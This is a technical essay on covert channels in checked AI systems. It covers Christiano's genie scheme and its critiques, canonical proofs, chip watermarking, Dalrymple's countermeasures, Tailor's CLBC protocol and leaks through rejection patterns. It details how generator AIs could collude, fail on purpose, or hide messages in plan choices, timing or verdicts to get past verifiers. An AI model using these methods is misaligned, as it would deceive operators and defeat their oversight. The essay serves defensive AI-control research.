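Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the genies could coordinate without communicating. Each could work out that the others were in the same situation, predict what they would do, and settle on the same plan. He drew on *timeless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if it were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. The genies wouldn't need the same goals, as long as they would all do better by coordinating.

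In the discussion of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jsteinhardt suggested a plan that they could all find independently. They would pick the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message, and fail every question that this proof doesn't fit. In the small example, if 110 were that proof, they would produce the right-hand column of the table. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) later formally modeled a related kind of bargaining, in which agents with different values and no contact can gain by cooperating, because an agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents will cooperate too.

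If the generators collude, they can steer the search to any acceptable string, which restores the full 1.6 bits of the small example. The scheme's protection therefore depends entirely on the incentives.

Christiano accepted this and replied that he could let the genies talk freely. A genie that fails on purpose gets its worst possible outcome, and nothing the others do afterwards can make up for it. Each genie puts avoiding punishment first, so it prefers all of them being honest to all of them colluding. In jimrandomh's terms, this is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

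A commenter called nshepperd then described how the others might make up for it. The proof could lead people to release an AI built to serve a compromise among all the genies' goals, so that each genie got a small share of what it wanted. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if a genie valued that share more than avoiding the punishment. He needed genies that valued the operator's reward now over control of the world later, such as an AI whose only goal is for somebody to press a reward button before anybody presses a punishment button. He thought such a goal would be far easier to specify than human values.

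Vladimir Nesov asked why an operator who can motivate generators so well needs the elaborate questioning, instead of asking one of them in plain English for the shortest proof it can find. Christiano answered that the operator can't punish a lie without catching it, and can't tell whether the generator knew of a shorter proof. Under his scheme, the operator only has to punish failures, which are always visible. This is a good reason for asking narrow questions, but it doesn't show that a generator would have the right goals. jimrandomh, who had defended the logic of the scheme, thought it very unlikely that one would. A generator that took over the world might, for example, find a way to undo its punishment. DanArmak added that keeping any goal stable while an AI rewrites itself might be the hardest part of making AI safe.

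The operator has to punish every failure because a generator that cannot pass looks just like one that chose to fail. As the commenter apophenia pointed out, a genie can prove that a solution exists by producing it, but for problems like satisfiability, nobody knows of a comparably short proof that no solution exists. In the honest run of the small example, four of the six generators face impossible questions, and the operator destroys all four. Christiano saw no danger in this, since a generator that can't pass has no influence on its verdict. But the prospect of punishment for an impossible question may give generators a reason to collude.

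### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

Christiano later added two notes to his post. In the first, he wrote that his argument needed a proof that a rational agent would submit a solution whenever it could, and that nobody knew how to prove such statements. He compared his reasoning to the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box with a smaller prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the second box. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always seems to add something, yet players who take only the closed box end up richer. Christiano rejected that reasoning for the boxes, so he could no longer rely on it to show that a generator gains nothing by failing. He also described an AI that wants somebody to press its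 reward button but might hold back, because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that whether the real button gets pressed depends on the simulated AI's restraint.

In the second note he wrote that the scheme didn't work at all and referred readers to comments by cousin_it and Wei Dai. cousin_it worried that an AI that considers every world that might contain it could conspire with AIs it had never met. In April 2012, Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he still believed in the scheme in light of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a puzzle Wei Dai had devised.

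In the puzzle, a machine that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. It has control because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, a machine that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before they knew the digit, both machines would have wanted to agree to swap control, because the swap gives each an even chance of getting 10²⁰ of what it wants instead of 10¹⁰. Once the paperclip machine has calculated the digit, keeping the agreement would leave it with no paperclips. Wei Dai asked whether it should keep the agreement anyway. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a simpler version and suggests that an agent writing its own decision rule in advance would probably want the rule to honour the deal.

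Wei Dai argued that a generator might make such a commitment before looking for a proof, when it doesn't yet know whether it will be a winner or a loser. A loser might be a generator that gets an impossible question, so that the operator will destroy it however honest it is. At that stage, every generator might favour a pact in which some winners fail on purpose and whichever AI escapes helps the rest. A generator that keeps its pacts would then fail even after finding a valid proof. This argument undermines Christiano's claim that rational generators would never collude, but it doesn't show that they always would, because the pact has to offer something they value enough.

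Christiano replied to Wei Dai that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that the scheme didn't work. He added that he had stated the problem too loosely for it to be a well-defined challenge. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, he later worked on a variant of Wei Dai's puzzle at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop.

### Questions with only one answer

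jsteinhardt had suggested avoiding the problem by asking only questions that have a single answer. Christiano had mentioned the idea in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. Dalrymple later made uniqueness the first step of a proposal for checked plans.

A later forum proposal for a "gatekeeper" requires formal proof of uniqueness. The operator gives the checker a problem and a proof that it belongs to UP (unambiguous non-deterministic polynomial time), the class of problems for which a fast checking procedure accepts at most one solution for each input. Factoring a number into primes can take this form. For 91, the only list of primes in increasing order whose product is 91 is 7, 13, and a program can quickly test that both are prime. The checker verifies the proof and then passes the problem to the generator. After exactly one hour, the checker reports either the correct answer or nothing.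 The generator can therefore choose only between answering and staying silent, which conveys at most one bit.

This doesn't rely on the generator's motives, but it excludes most theorems and engineering problems, which have many acceptable answers. Random constraints could reduce the solutions to one, but the operator would usually have no formal proof that only one remained.

### Proving that an answer is the canonical one

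The operator could instead ask a question with many answers and require the generator to prove that its answer is the agreed one. In 2017, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues studied when this is possible. They built on *pseudo-deterministic* algorithms, which she and Eran Gat had defined earlier. These algorithms use random numbers but almost always give the same output for the same input. The 2017 paper extends the idea to an exchange between a fast verifier that uses random numbers and an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. In a checked AI system, the verifier is the checker and the prover is the generator.

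For every input x that has a solution, the definition requires a canonical solution s(x) with two properties:

- Some prover can make the verifier output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3.

If x has no solution, the verifier must reject with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the exchange brings these probabilities close to 1. A hostile prover can still cause a rejection, so it still controls one bit, as with the gatekeeper.

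Their main example is *graph isomorphism*. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and an isomorphism matches the points of one graph to those of another so that the lines match too. Two graphs can have many isomorphisms. For example, two triangles have six, so a free choice among them could carry about 2.6 bits. Goldwasser and colleagues take the alphabetically first isomorphism as canonical. It matches the first point to the earliest possible partner, then the second point to the earliest partner still possible, and so on. The prover must show that every earlier partner is impossible.

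Suppose one graph is the chain 1–2–3 and the other is A–B–C. There are two isomorphisms, and the canonical one sends 1 to A. A prover that prefers to send 1 to C must convince the verifier that no isomorphism sends 1 to A. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, keeps point 1 or point A in first place, shuffles the other two points, and asks the prover which graph it picked. The shuffled graphs look the same because the point in first place is an end of the chain in both. The prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If there were no isomorphism sending 1 to A, a powerful prover could always tell the graphs apart.

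This procedure resembles Christiano's search, but the prover has to prove each "no", so the operator doesn't need to trust the prover. The verifier can also run the tests in parallel, so the number of rounds stays fixed however large the graphs are. The version described here works only if the verifier keeps its random picks secret. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the procedure can be converted to use public random numbers, but the known conversion needs a much more powerful prover.

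They also proved, more generally, that a problem has a pseudo-deterministic proof with a fixed number of rounds exactly when a fast program could solve it by asking suitable yes-or-no questions. A question is suitable if a prover can prove its answer in a fixed number of rounds, whether the answer is yes or no. The program can then ask for the canonical answer one bit at a time.

NP-complete problems probably don't meet this condition. Suppose a prover could establish a canonical solution for every satisfiable formula in a fixed number of rounds. For any two formulas, the canonical solution of "the first or the second" satisfies at least one of them and so picks a winner. A formula with no solution can never beat one that has a solution. Goldwasser and colleagues show that there would then be a fairly short list of satisfiable formulas such that every other satisfiable formula of the same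 length beats at least one on the list. Any other formula of that length that loses to the whole list therefore has no solution. This would give short proofs of unsatisfiability, given the list and a suitable string of random numbers fixed in advance. It would also collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, to its third level. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse at any level.

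This result applies to the task Christiano designed his scheme for, because finding a short proof is NP-complete. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no exchange with a fixed number of rounds can force a generator to give one canonical proof for every provable theorem. The result does not rule out canonical proofs for particular families of theorems, or longer exchanges. If the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, a prover can show that a solution is the first in alphabetical order. But the known method needs a prover that can solve any problem that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes, and real generators are unlikely to be that powerful.

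*Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) restricts the theory to problems that ordinary algorithms can already solve in polynomial time, so that provers need only realistic computing power. In every protocol except the one for linear programming, a standard method for allocating limited resources, the prover takes at most a constant multiple of the time of the best known deterministic algorithm. An operator could in principle solve such problems with trusted software, so the generator mainly saves computing time.

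Even where these proofs exist, they fix only the final answer. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish them from *unambiguous* interactive proofs, in which the prover has only one successful strategy. Without that condition, a generator may be able to word its side of the exchange in several ways and still reach the same canonical answer. If an operator published the transcript along with the answer, the generator would again have a choice over what is published.

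## A checked plan that has to be carried out

An operator can delete a proof and keep the theorem, but a plan such as a delivery round, a chip layout or a hospital rota is useful only if someone carries it out. Anyone who watches that happen can see which of the acceptable plans the generator picked.

Even under a demanding specification, a generator may be able to choose plans that carry hidden messages without accepting worse ones. Chip designers tested something very similar in the 1990s, for reasons of their own, and found that adding a hidden signature often made a design no worse.

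### Signatures in chip designs

Semiconductor companies had begun selling one another circuit designs to build into larger chips, and the sellers wanted to be able to prove that a copied design was theirs. A photographer can sign an image by slightly changing its pixels, but a signed circuit has to work exactly as before. In *Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection*, Kahng, Lach and colleagues (1998) proposed *constraint-based watermarking*. The designer converts a signature into extra constraints and adds them to the design problem before solving it. Any solution still meets the original constraints, so it passes every check that the original specification requires.

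The paper's small example is a satisfiability formula with 14 variables and 556 solutions. A 113-character signature, made up of the paper's title and the laboratory's name, became 38 extra conditions, and only two of the 556 solutions met them all. A solution picked at random would meet them about once in 278 tries, so the signature provides about log₂ 278 ≈ 8.1 bits of evidence.

Spelling out the signature's 113 letters and spaces takes more than 500 bits, but a choice among 556 solutions can carry at most log₂ 556, or about 9.1 bits. Nobody could read the text off the solution, so the designer can only announce the signature and show that the solution fits it. A generator can send a readable message only if the message fits within the 9.1 bits.

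Larger designs have far more room for a hidden message. In *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection*, Kahng, Lach and colleagues (2001) signed industrial chip layouts, in which thousands of small standard circuits, called cells, sit in rows. The signature assigns certain cells to odd or even rows. Each cell has a one-in-two chance of being in the right kind of row by accident, so the chance that 50 cells all match is 2⁻⁵⁰. The signature can also survive some damage. If later adjustments pushed five of the 50 cells into the wrong rows, the chance of an accidental match at least that good would be about one in 475 million, which is about 29 bits of evidence.

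The signatures had essentially no effect on quality. Kahng and colleagues compared wire length, the number of connections between layers, congestion and the routing software's running time. On a design with strict timing requirements, signatures of 224, 448 and 896 cells didn't make the timing worse. If a generator could freely choose odd or even for each of 896 cells, the layout could carry up to 896 bits, or about 112 characters of plain text.

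They also tried to erase the signatures by swapping random pairs of cells, but the layout's quality fell much faster than the signatures' strength. Rerouting random connections did little harm to quality when the signatures were in the wiring, but rerouting enough of them to erase the signatures took nearly as long as starting again. An operator who tried to remove hidden messages from a plan by shuffling its details might therefore ruin the plan before removing them.

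Some hiding places are easier to clear. A field-programmable gate array is a chip that its buyer configures with a long file of settings, and the settings for unused outputs have no effect. Kahng and colleagues calculated that a chip with 1,024 logic blocks and a fifth of its outputs unused has room for 2,457 bits in these settings. A normalizer can set them all to zero, much as it can strip the comments from a Lean file. It can't do the same with the rows, because a cell's position affects the layout.

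### The price of a message in a graph colouring

Graph colouring shows more precisely when a hidden message starts to make a plan worse. The task is to colour the points of a graph, using as few colours as possible, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Compilers use it to decide which variables in a program can share a register, a small and very fast store in the processor. Each variable is a point, each register is a colour, and a line joins any two variables that the program needs at the same time.

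Qu and Potkonjak (1998), in *Analysis of Watermarking Techniques for Graph Coloring Problem*, signed colourings by adding lines to the graph, one for each bit of the signature. Each added line prevents the two points it joins from sharing a colour. The figures for random graphs are averages over ten runs.

| Graph | Bits in the signature | Colours without it | Colours with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 points, half of all pairs joined | 1,000 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
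| The same | 2,000 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Random, 250 points, nine-tenths of all pairs joined | 250 | 77.9 | 79 |
| The same | 500 | 77.9 | 82 |
| Register allocation, 864 variables | 864 | 54 | 54 |

The dense graph needs the most extra colours, because its existing lines leave little freedom. Most of the register-allocation graphs, which came from real programs, needed none. Qu and Potkonjak also proved that, as random graphs grow, a signature can become arbitrarily convincing with at most one extra colour.

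A readable message would have to be much shorter than these signatures. In the 1,000-point graph, each colour covers about 12 points, and two points that no line joins share a colour only about once in 47 cases. Most of the added lines therefore prevent a match that wouldn't have occurred anyway. By a rough estimate, a colouring would satisfy all 1,000 added lines by chance about once in 2³¹ times, so the 1,000-bit signature provides only about 31 bits of evidence. A second method packs the information more tightly by using the signature to choose a group of points that will share a colour. By Qu and Potkonjak's count, one such group held 110 bits and two held 210, and the colourings used an average of 86 colours in both cases.

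Even a specification that demands the best possible solution may leave many solutions to choose from. In *Fingerprinting Intellectual Property Using Constraint-Addition*, Qu and Potkonjak (2000) wanted to give every customer a different version of a design so that the owner could trace illegal copies. It was relatively hard to produce many versions on random graphs without losing quality, but they could generate millions of optimal colourings for every graph they took from real compilers. A free choice among a million optimal colourings carries almost 20 bits, and no test of quality can reveal it.

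### Dalrymple's five steps

The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* defends the idea of provably safe AI with a near-term example. In the comments, one participant argued that a hidden message is useful only if the receiver can detect and interpret it, so a gate that screens the outputs should be able to detect it too. The chip signatures count against this argument, because a gate may have access to everything the receiver does except the code needed to find the message. Kahng and colleagues used the signature to seed a pseudorandom choice of cells, so a person without the signature doesn't know which cells to examine. They also found it practically impossible to see any structural change in a signed layout.

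The same participant thought that David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad online, might want to consider formal guarantees that outputs are as simple as possible. Dalrymple replied that he was already thinking about the problem and described five measures, starting with the easiest case.

In the easiest case, the operator asks for a provably unique answer, as in the problems that Christiano's critics discussed, and there is no room for a message. Solutions with symmetries, such as lists whose items can come in any order, are slightly harder. Dalrymple would sort them or otherwise normalize them. In a register allocation, for example, the names of the registers are often interchangeable. With 31 registers there are 31! ways to assign the names, enough to encode about 113 bits. A normalizer that numbers the registers in order of first use removes all of those bits.

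If normalization is too hard, the operator can keep the solution inside an interactive box and only let users ask it questions, such as what to do next. Users would have to prove, for each question, that equivalent solutions would give the same reply. They could ask whether two variables share a register, because renaming the registers doesn't change the answer, but not which register holds a variable. Asking for the next action makes sense when the solution is a control policy, since two programs with different code can act identically in every situation. It makes less sense for a list of tasks in arbitrary order, because the replies would reveal the order.

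These measures deal with solutions that differ only in form. Dalrymple pointed out that most real problems also have many acceptable strategies that behave differently. For these he would prove an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of behaviourally different solutions, which limits the channel's capacity. He wanted this capacity to be very low for outputs that reach people, insecure computer systems or machines that synthesize biological sequences, and suggested that 2 bits a day might be acceptable. That would allow four distinguishable plans each day and add up to 730 bits a year. Whether this limit is safe depends on how much harm a few bits can do.

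Counting the solutions exactly is usually much harder than finding one. The operator only needs an upper limit on their number, but a crude limit won't be low enough. For a plan that consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, the obvious limit is 20 bits, ten times Dalrymple's figure of 2 bits. To lower the limit to 2 bits, the operator would have to prove that the specification rules out all but four of about a million combinations.

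Dalrymple expected there would often be too much freedom for such a limit. His last measure, *entropy regularization*, discourages the generator from concentrating on a particular plan. The generator submits a policy that spreads its probability over many acceptable plans, and random numbers of certified origin determine which one is produced. He suggested using generative flow networks (GFlowNets), machine-learning models that build an object piece by piece and learn to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given score. If every acceptable plan had the same score, an ideal GFlowNet would produce all of them equally often. Dalrymple hoped to bound how far the observable behaviour departs from an average of all correct behaviours, but said he had not worked out all the details.

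### Eight jobs in any order

Differences in behaviour are harder to deal with than differences in form, as a small scheduling problem shows. A generator arranges eight jobs on one machine, and the specification requires only that they all finish by a deadline. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so each schedule can carry up to log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits.

In the simplest version, the jobs are eight reports that a computer compiles overnight. No report uses another's results, and the staff collect them all in the morning. A trusted program can sort the jobs by number before the computer starts, so that their order carries no information. If the program sorted only the written schedule, and the computer still ran the jobs in the generator's order, anyone able to watch the computer could read the 15.3 bits.

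The program also needs to know which jobs depend on which. If job 3 needs a file that job 5 produces, sorting by number would break the plan. Only half of the orders, 20,160, would be valid, and a choice among them could still carry 14.3 bits. If the program always runs the lowest-numbered job whose inputs are ready, there is again exactly one possible order, and nobody is worse off.

Now suppose the jobs are repairs after a storm. One crew has to restore power to eight streets. The repairs take one hour, two hours and so on up to eight hours, and the specification requires the crew to finish them all within 36 hours. As before, every order passes. But the first street may have power within an hour, while the last has to wait the full 36 hours.

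Sorting the streets alphabetically would remove the message just as effectively as sorting the reports did, but the same street would then get its power back first after every storm. Unlike the tie-break for the reports, this one determines who has to wait, and whoever writes the normalizer makes that decision, perhaps without noticing.

The operator could use a rule with a better justification, such as repairing the quickest faults first. This minimizes the average wait, which is 15 hours, compared with 25.5 hours for the longest first and an average of 20.25 hours for a random order. Since the eight repairs take different times, the rule also gives a unique order. But if the generator supplied the time estimates, it could influence the order by adjusting them.

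Asking for a good order instead of the best one makes it possible to hide a message in the choice of order again. There are 92 orders that keep the average wait within half an hour of the minimum, enough for 6.5 bits. Even a tolerance of seven and a half minutes leaves eight orders, the best one and seven that differ from it by a swap of two neighbouring repairs. Eight orders are enough for 3 bits, which is more than Dalrymple's 2 bits a day.

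A lottery would give every street the same chance and keep the generator from influencing the outcome, but it would leave the average street without power for more than five extra hours. The operator could also compromise, for example by favouring hospitals and drawing lots among the other streets. Such a rule has to cover every tie that the generator could otherwise break.

### Why a limit on divergence limits the message

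Dalrymple's last measure allows the generator some influence over the outcome and tries to limit how much that influence can tell a receiver. The limit follows from a short calculation. Let s be the secret that the generator might want to send, and let pₛ(y) be the probability that an observer sees the behaviour y when the secret is s. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of pₛ from a reference distribution q is

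D(pₛ‖q) = Σ pₛ(y) log₂ [pₛ(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over all behaviours y. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as pₛ favours behaviours that are rare under q.

Let p̄ be the average of the distributions pₛ, with each secret weighted by its probability. This is what an observer who doesn't know the secret should expect to see. The *mutual information* I, which is the average number of bits that the behaviour reveals about the secret, equals the average of D(pₛ‖p̄). For any fixed q,

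average of D(pₛ‖q) = I + D(p̄‖q).

This follows from writing pₛ/q as (pₛ/p̄) × (p̄/q). The logarithm turns the product into a sum of two terms, which average over the secrets to I and D(p̄‖q). A divergence is never negative, so I is at most the average of D(pₛ‖q).

A checker can use this by accepting only policies whose divergence from q is at most ε bits. Every accepted policy is within this limit whatever the generator's secret, so the behaviour reveals at most ε bits of the secret on average. The checker can enforce the limit by examining one policy at a time, even though no single artifact shows whether it contains a message.

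The bound holds for any q that the operator fixes in advance, so q need not be the exact centre of all correct behaviours. But a poor choice of q makes the limit less useful, because good policies may fail the test. If q gives equal probability to M plans and the generator submits just one of them, the divergence is log₂ M, the same as the simple count.

For the eight streets, q can be the lottery, in which every order is equally likely. The generator might submit a policy that follows the lottery except after one storm in 100, when it uses an order the generator chose. The divergence is then about 0.07 bits per storm. It rises to about 1.06 bits if the generator chooses the order after one storm in ten, and to 1.9 bits after one in six. An allowance of 2 bits per storm would therefore let the generator decide who waits after about one storm in six.

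The calculation assumes that the receiver sees only the behaviour and doesn't know the random numbers. Suppose the draw is a number from 1 to 40,320, and the policy adds a secret number to it, starting again from 1 after 40,320, then uses the result to look up an order in a list. Every order is still equally likely, so the divergence from the lottery is zero. But a receiver who knows the draw can subtract it from the order's position in the list and recover all 15.3 bits of the secret number. To prevent this, the operator has to keep the draw from the receiver or have a trusted program convert it into an order by a rule that the generator can't influence. Regenerating an output from a fixed seed applies the same idea to a whole model. The generator also mustn't see the draw before it submits its policy, or it could adapt the policy to produce a particular order.

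Another participant doubted that such a system could make the leak very small. They expected the running time to grow in proportion to something like log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted leak, and thought a realistic system might leak about one bit per sentence. At that rate, a text of 1,000 sentences would leak about 1,000 bits. The operator could promise little more than that a gigabyte of data had not escaped.

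The bits do add up in this way, because the divergence of a long sequence is the sum of the expected divergences of its steps. A small allowance at every step can therefore become a large total. But the formula in the reply doesn't support the reply's pessimistic conclusion. If the running time really grew like log(1/ε), reducing the leak from half a bit per sentence to a thousandth of a bit would take only about ten times as long, and 1,000 sentences would then leak about one bit in total.

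The work would grow much faster if the operator had to estimate the divergence by sampling. Dalrymple mentioned this possibility when he spoke of a PAC (probably approximately correct) estimate, which is very likely to be close to the true value. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy misbehaves less than once in 1,000 draws, an operator needs about 3,000 draws without misbehaviour and must be able to recognize misbehaviour. A tenfold stricter limit needs ten times as many draws. A mathematical proof about the policy would avoid this sampling, but nobody in the exchange showed how to produce one for a large neural network.

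### Canonical messages between AI agents

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026), a preprint by a single author at the University of Maryland, describes a protocol called CLBC that combines several of these countermeasures and adds measurements. It is meant for language-model agents that work together and might collude by hiding signals in their messages. Each message has an envelope with separate fields for the text, the metadata, any requests to software tools, the timing and any actions in the outside world. A small verifier then admits the message to the shared record or rejects it.

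The verifier first puts the fields into a canonical form, which fixes the order of entries, the precision of numbers and the spelling of commands. It then checks six things:

- The message follows the current version of the policy.
- It uses the prescribed public random seed.
- It correctly continues the chain of earlier messages.
- Its underlying content fits an approved template.
- All the fields are in canonical form.
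- A valid proof or certificate links the parts together.

If any check fails, the verifier rejects the message before another agent can act on it. In one of Tailor's examples, an agent reports on a queue and could send a signal by changing the order of the entries or using a synonym for an approved command. The verifier allows only one order and one command, so the agent cannot use either to send a signal.

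A similar method fixes the wording of the text. The agent's allowed information is first put into a compact structured object, Z. A fixed program then turns Z and the public random numbers into the text, so the same Z and random numbers always produce the same wording. The choice of Z could still carry a hidden message, as could any channel that the verifier doesn't fully control.

Tailor's upper bound has a term for each of these. Let S be the secret that the colluding agents share. The information about S in all the admitted messages is at most

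Σ I(S; Zₜ) + Σ Rₜ,

where the sums run over the turns t of the conversation. The first term is the information about S in each turn's structured object, given the permitted information, the public random numbers and the earlier messages. The second is an allowance for leaks through timing, tools, the division of text into tokens, and actions in the environment. To prove the bound, Tailor adds up the information turn by turn and uses the fact that processing data can't create new information about a secret.

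The theorem assumes values for the allowances Rₜ but doesn't show that those values are accurate. If a designer allows 0.1 bits per turn for timing when the true figure is 3, the calculated limit is wrong even though the proof is correct. Tailor therefore asks operators to declare these allowances openly and treat them as obligations.

The lower bound concerns Z. If M valid alternatives remain in a turn, and the colluders can choose freely among them and decode the choice almost without error, they can send about log₂ M bits. Canonical fields don't reduce this number. In the storm example, CLBC could standardize every word of the repair plan, and the generator could still send 15.3 bits through the order of the streets. Tailor proposes to break such ties with a rule based on the public random seed, which would again decide by lottery who waits.

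To measure the leaks, Tailor trained decoders to guess the hidden state from the messages. A decoder's *advantage* is how much more often it guesses correctly than the best guess made without the messages. In the strict configuration, which used synthetic tasks and deterministic controls, the highest advantage was 0.0000. A separate estimate of the leaked information was at most 0.064 bits. Results were more mixed with small open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

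| Task family | Decoder advantage | Share of tasks solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.024 | 0.920 |
| Decisions by several agents | 0.036 | 0.982 |
| Tool use | 0.131 | 0.601 |
| TEPS (the preprint's label) | 0.256 | 0.842 |
| Planning | 0.345 | 0.670 |
| Negotiation | 0.345 | 0.842 |

The pattern largely fits the lower bound. A summary has to stay close to its source, while a plan or a negotiating position can take many acceptable forms. In planning, decoders' accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher with the messages than without them. Planning, the task family most like the output of a guaranteed safe AI system, was one of the two that leaked most and one of the two with the fewest exact successes.

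In a comparison with simpler defences, the average decoder advantage was 0.315 for unprotected messages and 0.241 when the system reworded them. Removing suspicious features lowered it to 0.181, while auditing the messages without blocking any left it at 0.315. A fixed template alone reduced it to 0.000, as did a deterministic overseer. These figures support strict formats, but they don't show that the proofs in the full protocol reduce leakage further. Tailor argues that the proofs give stronger assurance against an adversary who adapts to the defence.

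Tailor also ran such an adversary, a program that searched for signalling strategies while trying to keep the messages useful and inconspicuous. The highest decoder advantage was 0.05. The worst-case estimate of leakage was 2.585 bits (log₂ 6), the most that a choice among six alternatives can carry. That met the experiment's thresholds, but it is more than Dalrymple's allowance for a whole day.

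The near-zero results hold for the decoders Tailor tested. Two agents that share a secret code could do better than a decoder that has to learn the code from examples, and more capable models might find codes that these small ones did not. Tailor acknowledges that a low decoder advantage is evidence of security but does not prove it.

Full protection is also slow. With a proof for every message, the median turn took 27.5 seconds, so an exchange of 100 messages would take about 46 minutes. A faster version checks every message but requires a proof only for every sixth one. Messages without a proof took a median of 0.327 milliseconds, and the same exchange would take about eight minutes. Tailor recommends a proof for every message in high-stakes work that can wait, and the faster version for interactive use.

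The upper bound applies only to messages that the verifier admits. When the verifier rejects a message, it returns a code for the check that failed. An agent that can fail any of the six checks on purpose can choose among seven verdicts, including acceptance, so it can send up to 2.8 bits per attempt to a colluder that can see the codes.

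## What a pattern of rejections reveals

Tailor's rejection codes are one example of a channel that exists wherever somebody can see which submissions a checker rejects. The generator can use such a channel to send messages to outsiders and to learn about private data or an unpublished specification.

### Counting deliberate failures

A generator that fails on purpose can send up to one bit per visible verdict, or n bits in n submissions. If the checker also gives one of r reasons for each rejection, every submission has r + 1 possible outcomes, and the limit rises to n log₂(r + 1) bits.

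An operator may instead let the generator keep trying until it succeeds, so that outsiders learn only which try succeeded. With a limit of n tries, there are n + 1 possible outcomes, including failure on every try, so the outcome carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits. To send the number 613, the generator fails 612 times and then submits a good artifact. The table gives the limits for 1,000 tries.

| What the receiver sees | Possible patterns | Most bits |
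|---|---|---|
| Every verdict, with one of six reasons for each rejection | 7¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2,807 |
| Every verdict, without reasons | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| The number of the first accepted try | 1,001 | 10 |
| Whether any try succeeded | 2 | 1 |

The receiver may not need access to the checker's logs. Each try uses computing time, so the number of tries could show up on an invoice, much as data could leak through the bill in Lampson's example.

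The timing of a verdict can carry more information than the verdict itself. If the generator can make the verdict arrive in any chosen second of a ten-minute window, it has 600 options, or about 9 extra bits. If the receiver can measure the arrival time to the millisecond, the generator has 600,000 options, or about 19 bits. The generator can delay the verdict just by submitting a proof with steps that take longer to check.

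All these figures assume that the generator can produce an artifact that passes whenever the message requires one. If it can solve only half of its problems, unintended failures will garble the message. The best possible code then carries about 0.32 bits per submission instead of one, assuming the generator can't predict whether an artifact will pass. If it can identify in advance which problems in a large batch it can solve, the best code carries 0.5 bits per submission. A generator with its own copy of the checker can do this by testing its artifacts before it submits them.

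No single failure can be proved deliberate, but an operator might notice if a generator fails unusually often. The generator can still send a message without exceeding the expected failure rate. Suppose it could solve every problem, while the operator expects it to fail 5 per cent of the time. If it deliberately fails on 5 per cent of its submissions and uses the positions of those failures as a code, it can send about 0.29 bits per submission, or 286 bits in 1,000.

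### Programs that leak by stopping

Researchers in programming language security have studied a similar channel, in which a program leaks a secret by whether it halts. Many assumed that such a leak reveals only one bit. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed when this assumption holds and how wrong it can be otherwise.

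The assumption matters for tools such as Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, which analyse a program's code and reject it if secret data could affect its public output. They allow leaks through whether the program halts. Otherwise, programmers would have to prove that their loops end, or avoid loops that depend on secrets.

The one-bit estimate is correct for a program that shows only its final result. For example, a program might run forever if the secret is zero and otherwise set a public result to 0. An observer who sees the result learns that the secret is not zero, and one who never sees a result learns that it is zero, so one run reveals at most one bit.

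The estimate fails for programs that produce output along the way. In Askarov and colleagues' main example, a program counts up from zero, publishes each number, and enters an endless loop when the count reaches the secret. If the secret is 5, an observer sees the numbers from 0 to 5 and then nothing. The secret affects only where the sequence stops. All three tools accept this program, but they would reject one that counts up to the secret and then loops forever, although the two behave identically. A crash would reveal the secret as well as an endless loop does, so requiring every program to halt eventually would not close the channel.

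Askarov and colleagues also proved that this channel must be slow. At each step, the observer sees either the next output, which is the same for every secret that is still possible, or silence, which ends the run. A run of t steps therefore has at most t + 1 distinguishable outcomes, the same count as for the first accepted try in the table. A secret of N bits has 2ᴺ possible values, so a program that always reveals it needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 steps. Watching t steps improves an observer's chance of correctly guessing a randomly chosen secret by at most t/2ᴺ. For a 20-bit secret and 1,000 steps, that is about 0.1 percentage points.

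Computers are fast enough to make short secrets vulnerable anyway. On a 3 GHz machine, the program leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. Askarov and colleagues estimated that a credit card number, at about 50 bits, would take 18½ days. A 128-bit encryption key would take more than 10²² years at the same rate.

A checked AI system gets this protection only if the operator stops everything at the first failure. In the theorem, the first silence ends the run. An operator who restarts the generator after each rejection, or gives it another problem, lets it choose between success and failure again each time. The generator can then send a 32-bit secret in 32 submissions instead of about four billion steps. Running 100 copies side by side also gives the generator 100 separate stopping points.

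### A refusal that gives away the answer

Verdicts can also reveal secrets to the party whose requests are judged. Computer scientists developed a remedy for databases that answer questions about groups of people while keeping each person's data private. A program called an *auditor* stands between the user and the data and refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would disclose one person's data. The auditor corresponds to the checker, and a user trying to learn private data corresponds to the generator.

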